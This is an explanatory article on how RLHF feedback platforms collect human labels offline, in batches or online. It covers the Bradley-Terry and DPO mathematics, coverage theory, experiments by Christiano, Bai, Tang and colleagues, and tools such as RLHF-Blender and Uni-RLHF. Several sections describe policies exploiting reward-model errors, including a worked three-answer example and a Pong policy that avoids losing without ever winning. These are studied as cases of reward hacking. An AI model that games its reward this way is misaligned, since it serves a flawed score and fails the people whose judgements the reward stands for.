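# Platforms for collecting human feedback during online policy learning

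## How a policy learns from human judgements, offline and online

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places many of its early uses in control problems. It became widely known with ChatGPT, and developers now use it as one stage in turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. In outline, people compare samples of the system's behaviour, a program fits a scoring rule to their answers, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well.

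A feedback platform consists of the software and staff that choose the samples, show them to people, store the answers and send them to the training program. If all the answers are collected before training starts, the platform's work ends there. When people keep judging samples during training, the platform becomes part of the learning algorithm, because each batch of answers changes the system and therefore the samples that people judge next.

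### What people compare

The system being trained is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At each time step, the policy receives an observation of the robot's state and returns an action. A *trajectory segment* is a short run of these observations and actions, which *raters*, the people who judge the robot's behaviour, saw as a video clip one to two seconds long. Each *query* consists of two clips. The rater picks the better clip, calls the two equally good or says they can't be compared. The answer is recorded as a *label*, with weights of (1, 0) or (0, 1) for a clear choice and (½, ½) for a tie. Christiano and colleagues left incomparable pairs out of the database.

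For a chat assistant, the policy is the language model. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats this until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action and the finished response as the trajectory. A query now consists of one prompt and two responses. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for places to visit in Paris, where one response recommends Notre-Dame and the other advises against Paris and suggests the countryside.

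Raters cannot judge every action in hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, so a program fits a *reward model* to the labels they do give. The reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that gives any behaviour a score r, including behaviour no rater has seen. For the robot, it scores each time step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. For the assistant, it scores a whole response to a prompt.

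### From labels to scores

A rater supplies a choice and the reward model produces a number, so the fitting program needs a link between the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. For two behaviours A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so the probability depends only on the difference in scores. If the Notre-Dame response scores 2 and the countryside response scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers Notre-Dame is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. It would be 0.5 if the scores were equal and about 0.95 if the Notre-Dame response scored 3 higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

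To fit the reward model, the program minimises the sum, over all labels, of −log P(the choice the rater made). If the rater preferred Notre-Dame, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the rater preferred the countryside, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the correction to the score difference is also larger (proportional to 0.73 rather than 0.27). A tie counts as half a preference for each, which gives a loss of 0.81. Equal scores would reduce that loss to its minimum of 0.69, so ties pull the scores together.

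The model can be adapted to other kinds of query and to rater error. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the best of four responses, and put the exponentials of all four scores in the denominator. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that a rater responds at random 10% of the time. The 0.73 above then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71, and no prediction can exceed 0.95, however far apart the scores are.

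Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, for language models, one can even add a different amount for each prompt. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and one must set a common zero before comparing raw scores from two separately fitted reward models. Ziegler and colleagues set both the zero and the scale by normalising the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's responses.

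### From scores to a new policy

The simplest thing to do with the scores is to train the policy to raise them, and Christiano and colleagues do that with the robot. With a language model this goes wrong easily. The policy with the highest expected score would return the single top-scoring response every time, and any error in the reward model could decide which response that is. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, normally the language model as it stood before this training. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy earns

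R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference and β a positive number that sets the price of departure. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; hence the name *KL penalty*. It keeps the responses varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.

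The policy that maximises this objective has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β). The proof is short. With a little algebra the objective for a given prompt becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula. No choice of π affects Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two coincide.

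Suppose the reference policy gives the Notre-Dame response a probability of 25% and the countryside response 75%, with no other responses possible, and the scores are still 2 and 1. With β = 1, the odds on Notre-Dame grow from 1 to 3 by a factor of exp(1) = 2.72, which raises its probability to 47.5%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 71%, and with β = 0.1 to 99.99%. The smaller β is, the more the scores outweigh the reference policy's preferences. However, a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score.

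Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so the formula cannot be applied directly to a real language model. Developers instead approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of those that did better than expected.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids that stage by turning the formula round:

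r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their scores, so Z(x) cancels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x))), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

We can check this with the Paris numbers. With β = 1, the policy's two probabilities changed by factors of 0.475/0.25 = 1.9 and 0.525/0.75 = 0.7. The natural logarithms of these factors differ by 1, which is also the difference between the original scores. The policy's probabilities thus serve as an implicit reward model, so fitting the policy directly to the labels replaces the two stages of training a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it.

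### One test for offline, batched and online collection

This mathematics works whether the labels arrive before training or during it. Only in online learning, though, can a label change the policy and so affect which outputs people judge later. This difference matters because labels on old outputs may not provide a reliable score for the policy's later behaviour.

In *offline collection*, people give all their labels before policy training starts, so their labels cannot affect the outputs they are asked to label. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the policy as learning "without further interactions with the human". In *batched collection*, people label a set of outputs from the latest trained policy, training produces a new policy, and the next set comes from that policy. A label can therefore affect later sets but not its own.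 In *online collection*, labels arrive throughout training, on outputs of the current policy or a very recent one.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes offline from online learning by the policy that generates the responses. Offline, every response comes from π₀. Online, the responses in round t come from a policy πₜ that depends on the labels from rounds 1 to t − 1. With a budget of 6,000 labels, collecting them all in one round is offline. Collecting them in six rounds of 1,000 is batched, so labels from the first round can influence the other 5,000 queries, while labels from the last round can influence none. With 6,000 rounds of one label each, every label but the last can influence later queries. Real systems fall somewhere on this range, and there is no sharp border between batched and online collection. Ziegler and colleagues,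 for example, use "online" to describe a process in which they refit their reward model 19 times during policy training.

The words "by changing the policy" exclude cases where labels only affect which stored clips are queried next. For example, a platform might store 100,000 clips of an untrained robot and use the early labels to choose which of them to ask about next. This is still offline collection, because the labels did not influence the robot's behaviour in any of the clips.

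### On-policy updates and automatic labels

Two other distinctions are often confused with this one. An update is *on-policy* if the same version of the policy generated the outputs it uses, and *off-policy* if they came from anywhere else, such as another model, a human writer or an earlier version of the policy. Zhao and colleagues separate the on-policy/off-policy distinction from the broader offline/online distinction in reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines that broader distinction by whether the agent gathers its own data as it learns or has only a static log. If a robot keeps learning from last week's stored movements while raters label today's, its updates are partly off-policy and its label collection is online.

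Either a person or a program can supply the labels, before or during training.

In a common arrangement, a developer gathers labels, fits a reward model, freezes it and runs PPO. The policy generates fresh responses at every step and the frozen model scores them immediately, so the reinforcement learning is online and essentially on-policy. The human feedback is offline, because no rater judges the responses generated during this training. This combination causes much of the confusion over the word "online". *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. It counts a reward model's output as feedback from the environment and so classes RLHF as online and DPO as offline, but notes that other researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) also reserves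 "online" for methods that sample from the current policy, because the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses and estimating it requires fresh ones. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) treats RLHF as an online problem that developers turn into an offline one because asking people about every response is too expensive. The benefit a paper claims for "online" training may therefore come from fresh outputs, fresh labels or both, and it is worth checking which the paper used.

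A company might log its users' reactions and retrain its assistant once a month. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) describes such periodic redeployment as a way for large services to keep learning costs down. Feedback from March shapes the April model, and April's users judge that model's answers, so the collection is batched in month-long rounds. The developers of Claude and Llama 2 typically ran weekly rounds, as Xiong and colleagues report, with crowdworkers instead of customers. This depends on the company deploying each new model. If it never replaced the assistant that produces the logs, the collection would be offline even if it retrained every night. The literature also uses these terms loosely. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), for example, treats "iterated" and "online" RLHF as two names for one procedure.

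Online DPO has no separate reward model. In the version of Guo and colleagues, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, an annotator picks one, and the DPO loss updates the policy immediately. The policy's parameters influence both which responses appear and the loss, but the update treats the pair as fixed and differentiates only the loss. Collection is online because each label changes the policy that generates the next pair, and the updates are also on-policy. The annotator is a large language model, because human labels at every step would be prohibitively expensive, so the labels are automatic and add no new human judgement to training. With people as annotators, the same algorithm would collect human feedback online.

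### The loop

With a separate reward model, batched and online systems repeat five steps.

1. Generate: the current policy produces outputs. The robot moves for a while, or the assistant writes several responses to each prompt.
2. Select: the platform picks the pairs to ask about.
3. Judge: raters compare the pairs, and the platform records their labels.
4. Refit: a program fits the reward model to the labels collected so far.
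5. Update: a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to raise its scores under the refitted model, and the changed policy generates the next outputs.

Offline collection goes through the first four steps once and then repeats only the update, using whatever outputs the algorithm needs. Online DPO combines refitting and updating into one step. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) takes the steps in order, sampling from the current policy and then updating the reward estimate and the policy. Christiano and colleagues run all the steps at the same time. The robot keeps practising while people watch its clips, so a label may apply to behaviour from several updates ago.

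## Why labels on the policy's own outputs matter

Keeping raters at work while a policy trains costs more than collecting every label beforehand and makes training harder to organise. The usual argument for doing it anyway has four premises.

1. A reward model is reliable only on behaviour similar to what raters have labelled.
2. Training moves the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.
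3. Some of that behaviour scores highly only because the reward model is wrong about it.
4. Labels on the policy's new behaviour expose these errors, and refitting the reward model then corrects them.

If all four premises hold, a policy trained on fixed labels will drift toward outputs that its reward model scores incorrectly, and labels on the policy's own outputs will correct that drift. Each premise depends on conditions that some systems don't meet.

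### What each premise needs

Reward models give wrong scores on inputs unlike their labelled examples when the labels are few and the network has to extrapolate to everything else, as *RLHF Deciphered* explains. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Anthropic. Researchers trained reward models on comparisons between responses generated by language models, then used them to score two human-written responses to a question about US presidential elections. The better response plainly admitted ignorance. The worse one fluently stated that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them (the real numbers are 538 and 270). The reward models gave the worse response a much higher score. Sometimes, though, there is little to extrapolate. If raters care only about how far a robot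 travels, a few hundred labels may be enough to determine the right score for every movement it could make.

The policy moves towards high scores if the optimiser is strong, the KL penalty is weak and the reference policy gives the high-scoring behaviour some probability. Bai and colleagues set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.001. The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.1 points raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%. The penalty therefore barely constrained the policy, and Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have dropped it.

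Optimising against a reward model selects for responses whose scores are too high, even when the model's errors are random. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest score will then be 2.5 points too high on average. Bai and colleagues tested for this effect by splitting their labels in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This test can only understate the problem, because two models fitted to similar labels will share some errors.

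Fresh labels correct an error only if the policy makes it often enough for a rater to see it and the rater recognises it as bad. Bai and colleagues found that their raters often preferred responses containing broken web addresses. More such labels would have reinforced the mistake. Fresh labels also can't reveal a good answer that the policy never gives. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model learning from its own outputs improves in the situations it reaches, while outside examples can show it behaviour it does not yet produce reliably.

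### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives them probabilities of 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001. Scores that match raters' judgement would be 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C, the worst answer, a score of 2.5.

With β = 0.2, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/0.2). The multipliers are 1 for A, about 148 for B and about 268,000 for C. The products are 0.6, 59.2 and 268.3. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.2% for A, 18% for B and 82% for C, which the starting policy gave only once in a thousand times.

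The labels were unlikely to prevent this. If a platform draws 1,000 pairs of independent answers from the starting policy, the chance that exactly one answer in a pair is C is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, so on average about 2 pairs compare C with another answer. About one in seven such datasets has no such comparison, and the reward model can then score C only by its similarity to other answers.

After the update, the same calculation gives 2 × 0.818 × 0.182, or about 298 pairs in 1,000 that compare C with a different answer. That answer is B in 295 of them. The reward model predicts that raters will choose C in about 241 of those 295, but their true preferences lead them to choose it in only about 35. Refitting the reward model to these labels lowers C's score to about −1. Computing the next policy from the original reference policy, as in the scheme that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness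 of Greedy Alignment Methods* analyses, then gives B 99% and C almost nothing.

Finding the error this way meant first training a policy that gives the worst answer four times out of five. A smaller update would have exposed the error without making the policy so bad. With β = 0.5, C rises to only 4% of answers, but about 77 of every 1,000 pairs compare it with another answer, which is plenty to correct the score. This is a reason to collect labels after small changes to the policy, before a large change makes a small error common.

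### Coverage and distribution shift

The example shows a *distribution shift*: the policy produces outputs with different frequencies from those in the labelled data. *Coverage* describes how well the labelled data represent the behaviour that the policy may come to produce. *The Importance of Online Data* measures it by the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of

π(y|x) / μ(y|x),

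where π is the policy in question and μ is the distribution that the labelled responses came from. A large value means that the policy often gives some response that the labelled data rarely contain. For the three answers, the largest ratio after the update is C's, 0.818 / 0.001 = 818.

This ratio turns a small average error into a large one. The reward model's score for C is off by 3.5 points, a squared error of 12.25. The mean squared error is about 0.012 (0.001 × 12.25) over the starting policy's answers, but about 10 over the optimised policy's answers. Anyone who tested the reward model on held-out answers from the starting policy would have judged it nearly perfect.

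*The Importance of Online Data* distinguishes two coverage conditions. *Global coverage* requires a single upper limit, C_glo, on the ratio for all policies. In the example, C_glo is 1,000 because a policy could answer C every time. A real language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so its C_glo exists but is enormous. *Local coverage* requires a limit only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference policy. This limit is never larger than C_glo and may be far smaller.

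The paper's theorems compare two ways of learning from the same fixed labels, DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model. Performance is the expected true score minus the KL penalty. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned scores on the reference policy's responses, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C_glo × √ε. For RLHF, the local number replaces C_glo, provided the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. In both cases, reducing ε to a quarter halves the bound.

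DPO also needs global coverage, as a counterexample in the paper shows. In a numerical version of it, the reference policy answers A and B half the time each and never answers C, and raters like A and B equally. The DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so a policy that gives A and B 49.5% each fits the labels perfectly, and nothing in the loss prevents it from giving C the remaining 1%. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite. An RLHF run would have sampled C about once in a hundred responses and penalized it.

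Since both methods learn from fixed labels, the theorems are a case for fresh outputs. They don't show that people must judge those outputs.

### Two early experiments with new labels

Two older experiments did have people label new outputs. Christiano and colleagues ran one of them in 2017 on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then answered a query every 3 to 5 seconds, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment. The first clips came from an untrained policy, and queries continued throughout training at a falling rate. Once the policy had trained for twice as long, it received about half as many labels per time step.

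On the robotics tasks, 700 human labels were enough to come close to training on the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as labels from a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. Human labels did better there, apparently because the raters had instructions to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The Atari games took 5,500 human labels each. The policies improved on most of them, but the Qbert policy never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that uneven labelling may have contributed to the poor results by concentrating labels on a narrow range of situations. The backflip, for which no reward function existed, took 900 queries and less than an hour of the researchers' own time.

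Christiano and colleagues also trained policies with all the queries gathered at the start, to test whether the timing of queries mattered. They used simulated labels, with 700 for each robotics task (averaged over five runs) and 5,500 for each game (averaged over three). They report that this offline version performed poorly. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. An untrained player rarely wins a point, so early clips probably gave the reward model many examples of losing points and very few of winning them.

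The labels always matched the true reward, so careless raters can't explain the failure. But all the offline arm's clips came from the beginning of training, which is about the worst coverage possible. The experiment shows that labels on an unskilled policy's behaviour are a poor guide to a skilled policy. A fixed dataset that included skilled play might have done much better.

Anthropic's experiment, published in 2022, applied the idea to a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held conversations with the assistant and chose between two responses at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected three sets of data:

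- a base set from the initial model, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses;
- a rejection-sampling set, with 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmfulness, from a system that usually generated 16 responses and returned the one its reward model scored highest;
- an "online" set of 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, from RLHF policies that the team replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks.

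The team collected labels in weekly batches, mixing each new batch with the old labels to fit new reward models and train new policies. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the team deployed several versions of the assistant to workers at once to keep the data diverse.

The crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained only on the first two sets. But Bai and colleagues point out that the online assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could read twice as much of the conversation. They therefore ran a second test with equal settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons for each policy. One policy learned from the base set alone, and the other from an even mixture of all three sets, with about 15,000 comparisons from each. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

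The second comparison rules out the amount of data and the settings as explanations for the gain. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because another third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which may account for part of the gain. The workforce also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the policy. The newer comparisons were also harder for the reward model to predict, and perhaps harder for people to judge. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out labels on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data.

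### Separating fresh outputs from fresh labels

Anthropic's assistant had both fresh outputs and fresh human labels, so one can't tell which of the two improved it. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the labels fixed and changed only the source of the outputs. They used four public datasets on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. For each dataset, they fitted an 11-billion-parameter model to stand in for human raters and relabel every pair of responses. In the offline arm, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from those pairs. In the online arm, a reward model of the same size learned from the same pairs and then judged fresh responses from the policy. Both arms used the same loss function for the policy.

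Tang and colleagues measured how often the 11-billion-parameter model preferred each policy's responses to those of a fixed strong policy, over 2,048 prompts. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting point, so that neither arm had an advantage from moving further. In both arms, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting point. The online arm generally did better at a given distance and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. It did so even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline arm and only one for the online arm.

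Tang and colleagues then tested whether coverage, the wider range of responses the online arm trained on, explained the gap. They saved every pair that the online arm had generated, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. If coverage were the only cause, this policy should have caught up. It improved little on three datasets and came close to the online arm on the fourth, general chat. They concluded that coverage alone can't explain the difference and that the order of the data matters, since the online policy trains on each pair when it is likely to produce such responses.

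Their other results limit that conclusion, because they show that the importance of order depends on the loss function and the size of the model. With a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response, training on the shuffled pairs nearly matched online training. The gap between shuffled and online data also narrowed with larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, on two of the three tasks tested. Performance stayed level under light shuffling and dropped only under heavy shuffling.

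This is consistent with the coverage theorems, which limit how bad a policy can be once it has fitted its data to a given accuracy. Tang and colleagues observed the training itself, in which a policy may learn little from responses it would rarely produce. They tested this by training an offline policy on pairs drawn entirely from the online arm's strong final policy. The offline policy improved only slightly, even though the responses were good. Training on pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked much better.

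Neither arm received new labels from the 11-billion-parameter model during training, so the online arm's advantage came from fresh outputs alone. However, the experiment supports the premise that reward models become unreliable on outputs unlike those in their labeled data. The reward model's agreement with the larger model declined as the online policy's outputs moved away from the original pairs.

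Fresh outputs can help even without scores. *The Importance of Online Data* proposes HyPO, a variant of DPO that learns preferences from fixed pairs but computes a KL penalty on new, unlabelled responses. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 49 rather than 69. These figures are averages over three runs. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which scores its fresh responses with a reward model.

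Later experiments vary the freshness of the policy's outputs more finely. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a copy of the policy generates the responses and receives the newest parameters only every s updates. At s = 1 training is fully online, and larger values bring it closer to offline training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares iterative DPO with several offline methods, all using the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its own method trains the policy on a preference model's estimated probabilities, such as 73% for A over B, which contain more information than a choice alone. Experiments like these can show how much of the online advantage offline training can recover. Measuring what fresh human judgement adds would require training two policies on equal numbers of human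 labels, one with labels on old outputs and the other with labels on new ones, while keeping the raters, settings and method of choosing pairs the same.

### When fixed labels are enough

A broad enough dataset could already contain the policy's future mistakes if developers can list the ways the policy might go wrong and collect enough examples of each. This is easy in the three-answer example. If the platform showed A, B and C equally often, about 444 of 1,000 independent pairs would compare C with another answer before any training took place. It is harder with free text, because someone has to think of a mistake like C before collecting examples of it.

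Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that online learning is unnecessary for research agents, which are language models that answer hard questions by searching the web. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 33,000 recorded searches and then on about 21,000 preference pairs, all collected in advance. It scored 26.6 on a benchmark of difficult Chinese search questions, while a 32-billion-parameter agent whose training included online reinforcement learning scored 25.5. Their approach also avoided the search fees of online training, which came to about $350 for 50 updates in their own trial.

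But the two agents differ in their data and base models as well as in their training, and other entries in the same table favour online learning. Another 8-billion-parameter agent, trained online, scored 31.8. Adding online training raised a 30-billion-parameter agent's score from 28.3 to 44.1, though a 9-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 15.7 to 15.1. OffSeeker's preference pairs were also its own outputs, generated just before the preference training and scored by another language model. Its success therefore fits the finding of Tang and colleagues that offline pairs work best when they are close to the starting policy. Offline data of this kind may well be enough when a policy needs only one modest improvement. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) found that, on 2,000 prompts, every starting policy tested gave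 its own responses a higher probability, on average, than those in a widely used public dataset. That is almost bound to happen, but it means that even a large public dataset may have few examples of what a particular policy does.

A second objection is that the KL penalty already keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. Whether it does depends on β, as the three-answer example shows:

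| Policy | A | B | C | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 35.4% | 63.9% | 0.7% | 0.63 |
| β = 0.5 | 16.2% | 79.8% | 4.0% | 0.76 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.2% | 18.0% | 81.8% | −0.64 |

With β at 1 or 0.5, the policy improves despite the wrong score for C, and a developer satisfied with that improvement does not need new labels. But the penalty limits how often the policy gives B, the best answer, as well as C. With a correct reward model and β = 0.2, the policy would give B 99% of the time and the mean true score would be 0.99. A stronger penalty therefore protects against reward model errors but limits improvement, and choosing β well requires some idea of how large those errors are.

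A small KL divergence is also weaker protection than it sounds. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that the divergence of an RLHF policy is at most 2R/β if no score exceeds R in absolute value. In the example, with β = 0.2, this limit is 2 × 2.5 / 0.2 = 25, but even a policy that always answered C would have a divergence of only 6.9, so the limit excludes nothing. The divergence is also an average, so it can stay small when the probability of a rare response changes greatly. A response could become 148 times as likely, going from 0.0135% to 2%, while the total divergence stayed below 0.1.

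The third objection is that a good reward model can score fresh outputs without more human labels. Much of the evidence above supports this. Tang and colleagues' online policies beat their offline ones using a reward model fitted entirely to old pairs. Such a model only has to rank the policy's current outputs in roughly the right order. The objection also holds where a program can check an answer exactly, as with many mathematical problems, because the reward has no errors for the policy to exploit.

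In other cases, someone has to collect new labels to find out whether the reward model still ranks answers correctly. This check can take far fewer labels than full online collection. In the three-answer example, 20 of the optimised policy's pairs of B and C would be enough. The reward model predicts that raters will choose C about 16 times, but they would choose it about twice. If the predictions match the raters' choices, training can continue on the existing labels. Otherwise, the 20 new labels are the first new data for refitting the reward model.

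## The parts of a feedback platform and what it must record

A platform handles each query much the same way whether it collects 20 labels to check a reward model or thousands to train one. If all the labels are collected before training, a folder of video clips and a spreadsheet can be almost enough. If they are collected during training, the platform has to work while the policy, the reward model and the stored behaviour keep changing.

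### One query, from behaviour to reward

Suppose a rater is about to compare two clips of a simulated two-legged robot learning to do front flips. The query starts at the *environment interface*, which runs the policy and turns the robot's movements into video. For a chat assistant, the interface is a server that runs the language model. An offline tool only has to read saved files. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers add a dataset by writing three functions that load, sample and display the data. An online platform also has to connect to a running training program and keep up with the newest version of the policy.

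The interface saves the behaviour in an *output store*. This is a fixed set of files in offline learning, but online it is often the *replay buffer*, a store of past behaviour from which the robot keeps learning. A full buffer usually overwrites its oldest contents, so the platform should copy both of a query's clips elsewhere. Otherwise a rater might answer a query whose clips no longer exist.

A *query sampler* picks the two clips. An offline sampler can list all the queries before any rater starts work. An online sampler has to choose repeatedly from a store that keeps changing, and it needs a record of which queries are still unanswered so that it doesn't repeat them.

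The *rating screen* shows raters the clips, instructions and buttons. In offline collection, the people who write the instructions can look through the behaviour before writing them. In online collection, a robot may start flipping backwards halfway through training, and someone has to decide how raters should judge that and change the instructions while labels are still coming in.

A *translator* turns the rater's click into data. If the rater picks the left clip, the translator attaches the weights (1, 0) to the two clips' identifiers. When feedback is collected offline, a researcher who finds that the translator swapped left and right can fix it and run it again before training starts. Online, the reward model may train on the label within minutes, so the same mistake could change the policy before anyone notices.

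The translated answer goes into the *label store*. A plain file is enough for offline learning. During online learning, several raters write to the store while a training program reads from it, so a shared database works better. Yuan and colleagues use one for this reason.

Finally, the *reward trainer* fits the reward model to the labels. It does this once in offline learning, but in online learning it needs a rule for when to refit and has to pass each new version to the program that trains the policy. If the policy learns from stored behaviour, the platform also has to recompute the rewards for that behaviour.

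### RLHF-Blender

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application for studying how people give feedback and what affects its quality. The application has a configurable rating screen, a feedback processor that contains the sampler and the translator, and a connection to existing software for training reward models. The sampler can pick episodes at random, show them in order of quality or age, or select informative ones, such as those on which the reward model has a high loss. It can switch between these modes during an experiment. Raters can also browse the stored episodes and choose for themselves.

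Raters can give five types of feedback. They can score an episode with a slider, rank episodes by dragging them into order, correct an action, demonstrate the task themselves or brush over the important parts of an image. These answers have little in common, so the translator describes each of them by the same six properties:

- its granularity: one state, a segment, an episode or the agent's behaviour as a whole;
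- whether it concerns behaviour that the rater observed or behaviour that the rater generated;
- whether it is absolute or relative to other behaviour;
- whether it concerns particular instances or general features;
- whether the rater meant to evaluate, instruct or describe, or had no such intention;
- whether the rater expressed it explicitly, as with a button, or implicitly, as with a glance.

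The translator converts a choice between two clips into an explicit, relative evaluation of observed segments, and a demonstration into an explicit, absolute instruction that consists of a generated episode. It also adds a reference to the behaviour that the feedback is about and metadata such as the time and the user.

This common format lets a researcher combine types of feedback. For example, a correction can become a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original. Only the original is the policy's own output, so this pair covers the policy's behaviour less well than a pair of its own clips. Metz and colleagues say that generated behaviour therefore needs separate treatment, and their format keeps the information this requires.

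RLHF-Blender can work online. During a session, it can train a reward model on the participant's feedback, train the policy on that reward model and show the participant the new policy's behaviour. But Metz and colleagues prefer the offline mode, because online mode may need careful synchronisation or tuning. For example, if the policy improves too slowly, a participant may see no change before the session ends.

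Metz and colleagues suggest collecting episodes beforehand from agents of different skill levels and showing better and better ones as the session goes on. To the participant this looks like training, but the collection is offline. The method is useful for studying raters because every participant can judge the same clips in the same order, and if the environment has a true reward, the researcher can check the answers against it. But it can't show what happens when a rater's mistakes alter the behaviour that the rater judges next. The system was still under development when the paper appeared, and they had not yet tested it in a large user study.

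### Uni-RLHF

Uni-RLHF also supports five types of feedback, but only three of them train a reward model:

| Feedback | What the rater does | What the platform stores | What the feedback trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Picks the better of two clips or calls a tie | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½) | The reward model |
| Attribute | Compares two clips on several attributes, such as speed and stride | One pair of weights for each attribute | A model of the attributes' strength, then the reward model |
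| Evaluative | Rates one clip, for example as bad, average or good | A whole number, starting at 0 | The reward model |
| Visual | Marks the objects in an image that matter | The corner coordinates of a box around each object | A model that highlights important regions for the policy |
| Keypoint | Marks the decisive moments in a clip | A list of time steps | A model that gives the policy its next subgoal |

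For visual feedback, an object detector first marks everything in the image, then the rater removes whatever is irrelevant. Visual and keypoint feedback change the policy's input instead of its reward, so a platform that collects them online must track another changing model.

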